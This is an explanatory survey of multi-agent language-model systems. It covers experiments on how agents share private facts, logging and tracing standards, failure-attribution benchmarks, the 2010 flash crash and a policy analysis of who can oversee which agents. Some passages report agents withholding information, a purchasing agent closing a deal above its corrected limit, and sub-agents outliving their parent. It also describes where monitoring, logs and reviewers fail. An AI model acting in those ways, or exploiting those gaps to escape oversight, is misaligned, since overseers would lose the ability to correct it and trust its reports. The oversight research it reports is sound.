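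Chu and Shen tested both situations with small open models. Combining the probabilities in this way worked perfectly for the sensors with both versions of Qwen3.5. In a longer version of the connector task, the product's capacity and temperature rating also had to meet the order's requirements. The same method gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, but a program that always answered "no" would do about as well, because only 28% of the possible combinations of order and product are compatible. When the agents instead sent their facts to a final model that made the decision, the answer was right in all 60 cases.

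### Asking first

Even when messages can contain the relevant facts, the sender may not know which facts are relevant. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code, and another has a manual that lists whether each code requires a repair. If the manual has 64 entries and the second agent doesn't know the code, it must send roughly 64 bits to be sure of including the answer. If the first agent sends its code, the code takes six bits and the reply takes one.

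Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent entries without knowing the code, only seven fitted, and the right one was among them in 29 of 100 cases. The final model had to guess in the rest and was right in 74 cases overall. When the agent with the code spoke first, both versions of Qwen3.5 were right in all 100 cases.

Asking first was unnecessary when the manual fitted into the message. After Chu and Shen compressed it into a string of digits and letters, the larger Qwen model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without a prior question. The question-first method also depends on the agent actually asking. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with the method than without it (35 correct answers against 37). The final model answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code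 and the right entry.

Asking is harder in a hidden profile. The agent with the error code knows what it needs, but a village leader who has heard about the dam may not realise that the river's height matters, or that another leader knows it. Li and colleagues found that the better models asked others for missing facts and said when a fact was new to them, while the weaker ones agreed on an option before the private facts came up.

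### Choosing whom to ask

An agent with several partners also has to learn which of them is worth asking. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate arithmetic questions to either of two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had picked each partner and how well each had done. In most of the 30 runs, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model settled within a few rounds on one partner, often the less accurate one, and kept it for nearly all 50 rounds.

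This can happen, for example, if an agent tries each partner once and then always picks the one with the better record. If the better partner fails its first question and the other succeeds, the agent never returns to the better one. With these success rates, that happens in 20% of runs (0.4 × 0.5).

The test was also hard. Asking each partner 25 questions isn't enough to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, and an agent that always picks the worse partner loses only five correct answers in 50 on average. The agents' early commitment is more informative than their final choice, because they stopped testing long before they had good evidence.

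Such a commitment hurts performance more when the most useful partner keeps changing. Choi and colleagues gave ten agents one passage each, with only two passages relevant to the question, and reassigned the passages at random for every question. The agents had their partners' past results and instructions to balance trying new partners against returning to good ones. They still did worse than agents that picked partners at random.

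In another experiment, GPT-5 worked with three much smaller models and chose one of them, Qwen 7B, in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had hardly tested the others.

Choi and colleagues' remedy takes the choice away from the language model. A separate rule gives each partner the score

estimated benefit + α × uncertainty

and picks the highest, where α sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose α is 1. Blue has an estimated benefit of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while Green has 0.5 and 0.3. The rule picks Green, 0.8 to 0.7, because less is known about Green. The estimates draw on past results and on how much a partner's latest answer differs from the agent's own.

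This rule outperformed both random choice and the language models' own choices. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, its total expected loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T log T. In the worst case, an agent that always follows the best record so far has a loss that grows in proportion to T. But the rule needs feedback on whether answers were right, which many working teams don't get.

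*MASBench* tested ways of choosing when and whom to message in a grid world where agents collect resources and can message one teammate at a time. Agents that first decided whether a message was necessary and then chose the recipient scored 2 to 7 points higher out of 100 than when the recipient was random, and used 28–36% fewer tokens on messages.

### Good messages that don't add up

Judging messages one at a time can be misleading. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors instructed a builder to construct a model from coloured blocks. Each director saw one wall of the finished model, and the builder saw only the unfinished model. A long block could look long to one director and short to another who saw only its end. On each of 20 turns, one to three directors spoke, and the builder then added or removed a block or asked for clarification. The software offered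 the builder up to five moves that would make progress, to keep the builder's limitations from dominating the results.

Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors. The seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open ones on reasoning about their own wall (0.83 against 0.66) and on the quality of their individual messages (0.64 against 0.50). But teams with proprietary directors made less progress (0.39 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1). Gemini 3 Flash, a proprietary model, made the most progress of all 15, at 0.68, while five of the other six proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.33.

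The teams that did badly removed too many blocks. Three directors may each notice a different mistake and ask the builder to correct it, but the builder can follow only one request per turn, and every removal takes a turn it could have used to add a block. Directors that made more use of what only they could see tended to request more removals. This is a correlation across 15 models, so it doesn't establish that using more private information caused the removals.

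The scores for individual messages were almost the same whether or not the builder went on to make one of the suggested moves, so an evaluator who read each director's messages separately could not have told the good turns from the bad ones. The score that did differ measured whether the messages together were enough to identify a good move. That difference is less useful and unsurprising, because the score is close to a definition of success. However, GPT-4o mini did all the scoring, and nobody checked its judgments against people's.

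### When the facts have arrived

HiddenBench excludes generated tasks that GPT-4.1 could not usually solve when given all the facts, so it is poorly suited to finding cases where agents have the information but fail to use it. Harder decisions reveal more of these failures.

Chu and Shen extended the repair manual to 1,024 entries and delivered all of it in compressed form, along with the code. The larger Qwen model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when its reasoning allowance was eight times as large. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers and needed far shorter messages, but the extra model calls used about eight times as many tokens as reading the whole manual with the original allowance.

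Agents can also lose track of what others have told them. In *MASBench*, five agents with private calendars looked for a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. With free discussion, agents running Qwen-Plus succeeded 13.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 40% when each agent kept a structured record of its free times and of the slots the group had proposed or rejected. It reached 63.5% when the agents also had to search, propose and vote in separate phases. Agents needed less support in a simpler task, in which two agents each had half the evidence for a question. Labelling their messages as requests, evidence or answers raised scores only modestly but shortened their exchanges by 45–73%.

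A recipient also has to decide which reports to believe. In one of Han's experiments, a false report followed the required format but contradicted the original record. Checking reports against the record, instead of checking only their format, raised accuracy by 50 percentage points. But in three other tasks, extra structure of this kind did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the model could already infer the same information from the raw records.

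*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much splitting information between agents lowers performance, separately from how hard the decision is. In one of its settings, a leader and two workers divide ten tasks among themselves. Each agent knows only its own resources and some of the common ones. A plan that exceeds the resources scores zero, and the best possible plan scores 100.

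| Model | Split information, with discussion | All information, one agent | All information, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The first and last columns differ only in what the agents knew at the start. DeepSeek lost 34 points when the information was split, GPT-5.1 lost 15, and GPT-4.1 mini lost only 5. Even with all the information and a discussion, GPT-4.1 mini fell 45 points short of the best plan, so its main problem was using the facts. GPT-5.1 lost more from having to pool the facts than from failing to use them well. The last two columns show that discussion helped even when no agent had anything new to disclose, apparently because it let agents correct mistakes.

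GPT-5.1 had a different problem when planning menus from written descriptions of the guests' tastes. Agents that each held part of the information scored 56.0, compared with 90.7 for one agent that held all of it. But 40% of their menus scored zero because they broke a constraint, such as using only the available ingredients, and the rest averaged about 93. An engineer could therefore recover much of the loss by checking menus against the stock before accepting them.

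Wang and colleagues also gave the agents a program that calculates the best plan from the agents' beliefs about the situation. When sharing out tasks, GPT-5.1 never adopted the program's final plan exactly. The program's final plans would have scored 96.7 on average, while the plans GPT-5.1 chose scored 76.1. The agents had evidently pooled enough information for a nearly optimal plan but then relied on their own calculations. Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made those calculations worse.

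## Records of working systems: what logs reveal about failures between agents

Wang and colleagues designed their own task, so they could compare GPT-5.1's plans with the best possible ones. People who run agents for customers seldom know the right answer in advance. When something goes wrong, they can examine only what their software recorded.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers keep three kinds of record. A *log* is a list of events and their times, such as "10:04, reserved one lamp for order 501". A *metric* is a measurement repeated over time, such as the number of failed tool calls per minute. A *trace* joins logs and metrics into one chronological account of a task (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, *Traccia*, 2026).

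A trace consists of *spans*, each covering one piece of work. Suppose a customer asks a shop's planning agent for a lamp, and the planner delegates the job to two sub-agents. The trace might look like this:

- The planner handles the request
  - The planner calls its language model
  - The stock agent checks availability
    - The stock agent queries the database
  - The order agent reserves the lamp
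    - The order agent updates the database

Each span records its own ID, the ID of the span that started it and the ID of the whole trace. When the planner delegates, its software sends these IDs with the request, and the sub-agent's software copies them into its own spans. An investigator can then start from a wrong reservation and follow the IDs back to the instruction that led to it. If a sub-agent's software drops the IDs, perhaps because another company runs it, the sub-agent's work shows up as an unrelated trace or not at all.

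### What the open standard covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for these records, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. A separate page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to the language model. In April 2026 the agent conventions still had the status "Development", and they change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions for AI systems in each of five successive releases.

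A trace can follow the conventions and still leave out a lot. Axiom's *Manual instrumentation*, a guide for programmers, lists an agent's ID, name and description as fields to fill in "when available". Recording the text of prompts and replies is also optional, because the text may contain private data and takes up space. Without it, an investigator can see, for example, that a planner agent called an order agent at 10:04 and waited two seconds, but not what the planner asked for.

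The conventions also have no field for what an agent believed about the others. If the order agent reserved a lamp because it assumed nobody else was selling one, that assumption appears in the record only if the agent wrote it down and someone chose to keep the text.

### Two clean logs and one lamp

Some failures don't show in any single agent's record. Suppose the shop has one lamp left, and two order agents, Red and Blue, are serving different customers:

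| Time | Red's log | Blue's log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:07.1 | Reads stock: 1 lamp | |
| 10:04:07.3 | | Reads stock: 1 lamp |
| 10:04:07.6 | Reserves 1 lamp for order 501, sets stock to 0 | |
| 10:04:07.8 | | Reserves 1 lamp for order 502, sets stock to 0 |

The shop has now promised the same lamp to two people, but neither log shows this on its own. Each records an agent checking the stock, finding a lamp and reserving it. No tool call failed, so the error metrics look normal, and the final stock figure is plausible because both agents wrote 0.

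Each customer's request starts its own trace, and neither agent called the other, so no ID connects the two reservations. To find the conflict, an investigator has to search both logs for everything that happened to the lamp. Counting the reservations is enough to detect it, but to explain it, the logs must include the stock readings, and the clocks must agree closely enough to show that both readings came before either reservation. If Blue's log left out its reading, Blue would appear to have ignored the stock.

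The shop could prevent this by having the database accept a reservation only if the stock still matches what the agent last read. Blue's reservation would then fail, and the failure would appear in Blue's own log.

It is hard to say which agent was at fault, since both did what they were supposed to do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking each one separately can't replace checking the whole system.

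### Sorting failures into classes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to find out which failures are common. They ran seven open-source systems, most of them on tasks from benchmarks already used to evaluate them. One, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents that design, write and test a program. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

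Annotators with experience of agents read more than 150 traces from five of the systems without a fixed list of failures. They noted whatever went wrong and grouped similar notes until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then applied the resulting list separately to the same five traces. They agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) They rewrote the definitions and tried again on new traces, and after three rounds kappa reached 0.88.

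The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three classes. An early version of the paper, based on just over 200 traces, gives these shares:

| Class | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking the result badly | 21.3% |

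The final version covers 1,642 traces and puts misalignment between agents at 32.3%. A language model labelled the traces because there were too many for people to read. In a test of this method, OpenAI's o1 agreed with human experts with a kappa of 0.77.

About a third of the failures fell into the class that concerns other agents, but not all of them were failures of observability. In the early version, the most common failure in this class was an agent acting against its own reasoning (14.0%), which could also happen to an agent working alone. Failing to ask for clarification made up 11.7%, and withholding information only 1.7%.

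That last figure is surprising, given that unshared facts were the main obstacle in the hidden-profile experiments. Agents in these systems may have held few private facts, or annotators may have overlooked facts that nobody mentioned, which are harder to notice than a repeated step. The published shares are consistent with either explanation.

The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are old models, so the shares may have changed. The shares also come from systems whose agents had a common orchestrator and workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. When agents work for different owners and keep private records, some failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, can't occur. Others get worse, and new ones appear. For example, an action that is faithful to one owner may be a failure for another.

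### Finding the agent and the step

To repair a failed run, an engineer needs to know which agent went wrong and when, not just that a third of failures involve misalignment. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test called Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 are short and come from teams assembled by a program. The other 58 are much longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

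The test is to identify the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Correcting a mistake here means replacing the agent's action with a correct one and letting the run continue from that point.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent that made the error was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

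Labelling the logs was hard for people too. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on it and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. If an agent failed to find a fact online, for instance, an expert had to visit the websites to check whether the fact was there.

### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 21% of the 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone. For example, if an agent answers the wrong question, its output doesn't show whether it misread the question or received the wrong one.

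Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and tool records, along with a description of each system. They gave a language model tools for searching these traces, then hid parts of the record and measured how often it still named the right agent and step:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
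| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Because only the record changed and the failures stayed the same, this comparison is unusually direct evidence of what an overseer loses when a log is incomplete. Missing information made it harder to identify the faulty step than the responsible agent. An agent's role often shows that it was responsible, but finding the exact step depends on knowing what the agent knew at the time.

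Finding the right step in these failures required more recording, but even with the complete trace, the model found it only 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step to test its guess raised accuracy to 33.3%.

### The best results of 2026

By late 2026, researchers had more than tripled the original accuracy on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the full set of 184 logs among the studies discussed here, naming the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. The method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It then asks a language model which correction would have made the run succeed.

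In one of the logs, a team had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. A reader who saw only the final answer might have suspected the browsing agent of missing the film.

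Other methods follow similar links. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards through the handoffs between agents. It found the exact step more often than ten earlier methods and used the fewest tokens, but the comparison did not include DeFA. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. With GPT-4o, its method found the exact step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones, or about 45% overall.

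Strong models come close to these scores without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several 2026 models to find the mistake in each log. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52.4% of the short logs and Claude Opus 5 on 50.8%, and both were right on 35.7% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on about half of the logs, including only 28 long ones, so a single log would change a model's score on long logs by 3.6 points.

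Prompts and set-ups vary between studies, so small differences in their results mean little. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole log at once, it found the faulty step in 17.9% of cases. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average of 52.0% for the same method across five sets of failures, some of which the researchers had created themselves.

Mistakes that researchers plant are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that compares the words and fragments of words in each step with those in the rest of the run. On Who&When Pro, a later benchmark made by inserting errors into runs, it found the exact step 90.9% of the time. A version trained on TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures, found the exact step in that collection 27.1% of the time. Part of the gap may be because fewer natural failures were available for training.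 But a program that relies on wording can do so well on planted errors only if their wording tends to reveal them, and an operator can't count on that with natural errors.

### How far experts agree

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently labeled 536 cases, and a fourth reviewed the evidence and chose the final label. All three had exactly matched the final label in only 35% of cases, and none had in 19%. A match required agreement on the types of failure as well as the location.

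Annotators can disagree by more than a few steps. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which uses very long runs, 185 pairs of annotations named different steps, and only 31 of those pairs were within five steps of each other.

Which agent is blamed for a failure depends partly on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Under the Who&When definition, step 4 is the decisive error, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's rules, it is step 6, because the run was still recoverable until the checker failed. An engineer could reasonably fix either agent to prevent the next failure.

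In other cases, no agent is to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to rule out broken software, missing permissions and faulty tests before blaming an agent, and to record the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. A benchmark that requires every failure to be attributed to one agent and one step has no place for a cause outside the agents or an unresolved one. For the double-booked lamp, it would force a choice between Red and Blue, although the obvious fix is to the database.

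### What operators report

Companies that run many agents together have published little about their failures. One of the more informative accounts, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), describes a lead agent that splits a question among sub-agents searching at the same time. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information. The engineers could not tell whether the agents were writing bad search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools until they added full tracing to the live system.

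To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's engineers monitored the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations. Such patterns could show, for example, that three sub-agents had made similar numbers of searches, but probably not that two of them had researched the same thing. This kind of duplication occurred during development, when one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others both worked on 2025 supply chains.

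The sub-agents could not coordinate with each other while they worked, and the lead agent could not redirect them until they finished. The engineers could therefore reconstruct what no agent had been able to see at the time.

The account includes no figures for how often these failures happened, and the company decided which ones to describe. Who&When, a public collection of traces, contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to check whether habits such as repeating steps are less common in successful runs. Nobody can yet calculate from public records how often agents in commercial use fail because of what they couldn't observe about each other.

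### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have a longer history of automated agents affecting each other without sharing their plans, and regulators can legally demand the records. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close.

The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September, nearly five months later. According to the report, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them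 back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

Like Red and Blue, each program was following its own rules. The seller's log would have shown a program keeping to its 9% target, but not that much of the volume came from other programs reselling the same contracts.

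The investigation was slow partly because exchanges and brokers kept separate audit trails with different formats and contents, and no single record followed an order from the customer through the broker to the exchange that filled it. Trading records also didn't show why many firms had stopped trading during the crash. The staffs had to interview the firms, and learned that many automated systems had paused when prices moved too sharply.

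In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. The 2010 report had not identified these orders. How much they contributed is still disputed, as is the role of the large seller.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The crash increased demand for a single record of the US securities markets, as Grygo recalls in *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. In July 2012, the SEC adopted a rule requiring the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT collects orders and trades in shares and options in a central database and links the events in each order's history, much as a trace links spans.

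In 2016 the system's estimated running cost was $55.8 million a year, but its 2025 budget was more than $248 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). It also raised privacy and security concerns because it held investors' personal data in one place.

The SEC has since reduced what the system does. In March 2026, it allowed the operators to delete data older than three years, process data more slowly and stop some reports, which it expected to save at least $50 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (SEC, 2026). *Declawing the CAT*, a note by the law firm Katten, says a separate order relaxed some of the requirements and changed how the system must link the events in a trading order's life. In April, the SEC opened a review of the whole system, including its funding, scope and design (XBRL International, *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail*,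 2026). By August, the SEC's chairman had written to the system's operators, calling for fundamental changes and noting that the system no longer collects personally identifiable information (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

A system like the CAT would have shortened part of the 2010 investigation, because the records of shares and options would already have been in one place. But the selling program traded futures, which the CAT doesn't cover, so investigators would still have had to match CAT records with records from the futures market. The charges against Sarao came almost five years after the crash. If operators had to keep records for only three years, they could have deleted those from that afternoon by then, unless someone had known to keep them.

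## Policy analysis and official reports: who can oversee which agents

The SEC could make the exchanges pool their records because it had legal authority over all of them. When two companies' AI agents deal with each other, there may be nobody with authority over both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, identifies who can see what in such cases and who can act on it.

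In one of its examples, a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a seller's agent over the quantity, price and delivery of servers. The manager gives the purchasing agent a limit of $20,000, realises partway through the talks that it should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's permissions system. But the agent checked its limit only once, before the talks began, so it closes the deal at a price above the corrected limit.

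A manager watching the purchasing agent negotiate would not see the mistake, because every offer was within the agent's original limit. The evidence is in several places: the new limit in the permissions system, the offers in the messages between the agents, and the reasons for accepting in the records of the agent and any sub-agents. Two agents can also settle a price faster than a manager can read the offers, and one of the agents may belong to another company.

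What the manager can do depends on the rules that bind both agents' owners. Gradient Institute distinguishes three tiers:

| Tier | Who can see what | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| *Singular governance*: one organisation runs all the agents | The organisation can read every agent's records | It can change, stop or overrule any of them |
| *Federated governance*: several organisations accept shared rules | Each reads its own agents' records, and whoever runs the shared system sees what passes through it | Each controls its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system can delay deals or suspend agents |
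| *Open environments*: no rules bind everyone | Each organisation sees its own agents and whatever the other side sends | Each controls only its own agents |

### One organisation runs both agents

Suppose the seller's agent belongs to the company's own IT department, which supplies servers to other teams. The company can then compare both agents' records with the history of the spending limit, cancel the order without asking anyone outside, and change the purchasing agent to recheck the limit just before committing.

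If several teams' agents order servers through one shared account, a company's log may show which account was used but not which manager was responsible. Gradient Institute suggests giving each running agent its own identity and linking that identity to a named person. Sub-agents may also keep running after the agent that started them has shut down. The company can build its software to shut them down too, and give each sub-agent a time limit in case that fails.

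A bigger difficulty is the number of decisions. Suppose ten agents each make 100 decisions an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check one. In an eight-hour day, the agents make 8,000 decisions and the reviewer can check 240, or 3%. A reviewer who had to approve all 8,000 would have less than four seconds for each. People in this position tend to trust the software and approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills to judge its work.

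The company can set a maximum load for each reviewer and pause low-priority agents when the queue gets too long. Software can approve small, reversible actions by fixed rules, leaving people to review the large, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. The company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. It can also reserve some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Similar methods are familiar from other kinds of automation, but the report doesn't measure how well they work with language-model agents.

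Complete records may still be too long or confusing to read, but tools that search, group and summarise them can help. A company can test whether its records are usable by giving reviewers the records of a finished job and asking them to reconstruct what happened and identify where someone could have stepped in.

A system can leave this tier without its owner noticing. If the IT department starts taking orders from customers, some customers may send their own agents, which the company will have no control over.

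Gradient Institute consulted Australian and other businesses in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected several agents, and that agents dealing with customers mostly followed narrow procedures. Its account of the other two tiers therefore relies more on simulations, early products and comparisons with human institutions than on long experience.

### Several organisations share rules

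Suppose the seller is another company in an online marketplace, as in the original example. The buyer can't read the seller's records. The marketplace can see the messages and deals on its systems, but not how either agent reached its decisions, unless the companies agree to share that. By the time the manager notices the price, the seller may have set stock aside or shipped it. The manager can't simply cancel the order anymore and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

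The marketplace could make such mistakes easier to undo by holding every deal for a cooling-off period. It could also require both agents to state the terms in a fixed format before they commit, which would give the manager something short to check. The marketplace's rules would still have to define terms such as "delivery date", which one agent may take to mean the day the servers leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive.

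If the two companies later disagree about what happened, neither has much reason to trust the other's log. Gradient Institute proposes a shared log in which each company cryptographically signs its own agents' entries. The signature proves that the company vouched for the entry, but not that the entry is true.

Some problems are visible only to the marketplace. Suppose hundreds of purchasing agents switch to the same seller after a small price cut. The seller raises its price as demand rises, and they all switch again. Each agent's record shows a sensible search for the lowest price, but together the agents make prices swing. The marketplace can see this pattern and slow it down by delaying orders. It can also look for sellers whose prices rise together. It would have to withhold the pooled price data from sellers, because they could use it to collude, and it couldn't rely on them to report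 collusion they profit from.

Testing is another job that neither company can do alone. The buyer can test its agent against an imitation of the seller's, but the result is only as good as the buyer's guess about how the seller's agent works. A joint test in an environment that both companies trust would be more informative, if the marketplace can persuade or require them to take part.

### No shared rules

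Finally, if the purchasing agent finds its seller on the open web, the company may not know who owns the seller's agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. If the servers never arrive, no marketplace can suspend the seller, which can come back under another name.

Reviews from other agents help only if identities are hard to create. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could register four agents and have three of them praise the fourth. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of people behind them, though these figures don't show that most of the agents were used dishonestly.

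Gradient Institute describes two ways for a company to run an agent that deals with agents owned by others. It can restrict its agent, for example to small payments and a narrow list of actions, and treat everything the other agents send as untrusted. This limits losses but gives up much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. Or it can join voluntary schemes through which agents prove their identities and check each other's reputations, though these cover only the agents whose owners join.

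The technical standards for such credentials exist, but there is no widely trusted organisation to issue them. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Someone would have to fund a similar issuer for agents and persuade people to accept it. The issuer would also need a way to cancel credentials. Current decentralised systems mostly make credentials expire quickly, which suits agents that run for an hour better than agents that run for months.

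### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

By early 2024, software for building agents already logged some of their actions, and some cloud companies monitored the use of their language models for abuse. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) considers how to extend such practices to keep track of agents. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, why and how, and assesses three ways of getting it.

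An *agent identifier* shows that an agent is involved in an interaction and may also show which agent it is. In the server purchase, it could be a line of data attached to every request. Whoever designs it has to decide which actions carry it, who can read it and how specific it is. A label that reads only "AI agent" would let the seller know that it isn't dealing with a person. A unique identifier would let a regulator trace a fraudulent deal to the company running the agent and ask the company to investigate or shut the agent down.

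The identifier could also link to an *agent card*, which might list the agent's user, its tools, its permissions and the results of safety tests. If the card had shown the corrected $10,000 limit, the seller's agent could have refused the deal. But the seller would also have learned the most it could charge. Gradient Institute mentions cryptographic methods that could help by letting an agent prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. The purchasing agent might prove that a price was within its limit while keeping the limit secret.

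*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's actions as they happen. The software could pause any purchase above a certain amount until the manager confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. Nobody has to store a record, which matters to customers with confidential data. However, it catches only problems that are recognisable at the time.

*Activity logs* are useful for problems that become clear only later. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds, interviews and hires job candidates over several years. Each decision might look reasonable, and a bias might show up only across many hires, or across many companies using similar agents. The logs may therefore need to be kept after the agent is no longer in use.

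All three measures are easiest to apply when a few companies run most agents for their users, because those companies already see all of the agents' inputs and outputs. A seller or a booking website sees only the requests it receives. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers can avoid the measures altogether. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud-computing companies could watch for large deployments of this kind, which use a noticeable amount of computing power, but small ones would be much harder to spot.

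### Privacy and power

Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption, partly because records of an agent's actions often reveal what its user does. The log of an agent that reads someone's email, pays their bills and books their travel would record much of their daily life. A company's logs could reveal its suppliers, its plans and the prices it is willing to pay. Some AI companies therefore offer business customers a service that keeps no logs. This protects the customer, but nobody can later investigate a deal that looked fine at the time.

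Regulators don't always need to see everything. They could receive totals, or records without names, and have to justify each request for more. The US futures regulator, for example, collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a certain size, which lets it add up their trades across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents could exempt small purchases. The regulator would still need some way to link agents to their owners, because otherwise a buyer could avoid the rule by splitting a large purchase among many agents.

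The objection about power is harder to answer. If a few companies run most agents, a government could watch many people by pressuring those companies. The companies could also misuse what they see. For instance, a marketplace that also sold servers could learn from its rivals' negotiations. An organisation that issued agents' identities could shut out a business by refusing to give it one. Chan and colleagues suggest letting users or their representatives decide how others may use the data, perhaps through a trust. That would take some power from the companies, though the trust would have to decide quickly when an agent was causing harm.

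### What companies have adopted

Progress on agent identifiers is most visible in payments. Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Commonwealth Bank debit cardholders and Westpac credit cardholders can authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. With such a system, the server seller would know that it was dealing with an agent, but not necessarily that the agent's limit had changed.

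Agents can identify themselves to websites by attaching markers such as Web Bot Auth to their requests. This is voluntary, so it helps honest agents prove who they are but does little to expose dishonest ones. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies that follow it to log the full chain of agents' actions. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry where agents can find each other and acquire reputations. As of August 2026, no reputation system in use could both resist fake identities and keep praise from crowding out criticism.

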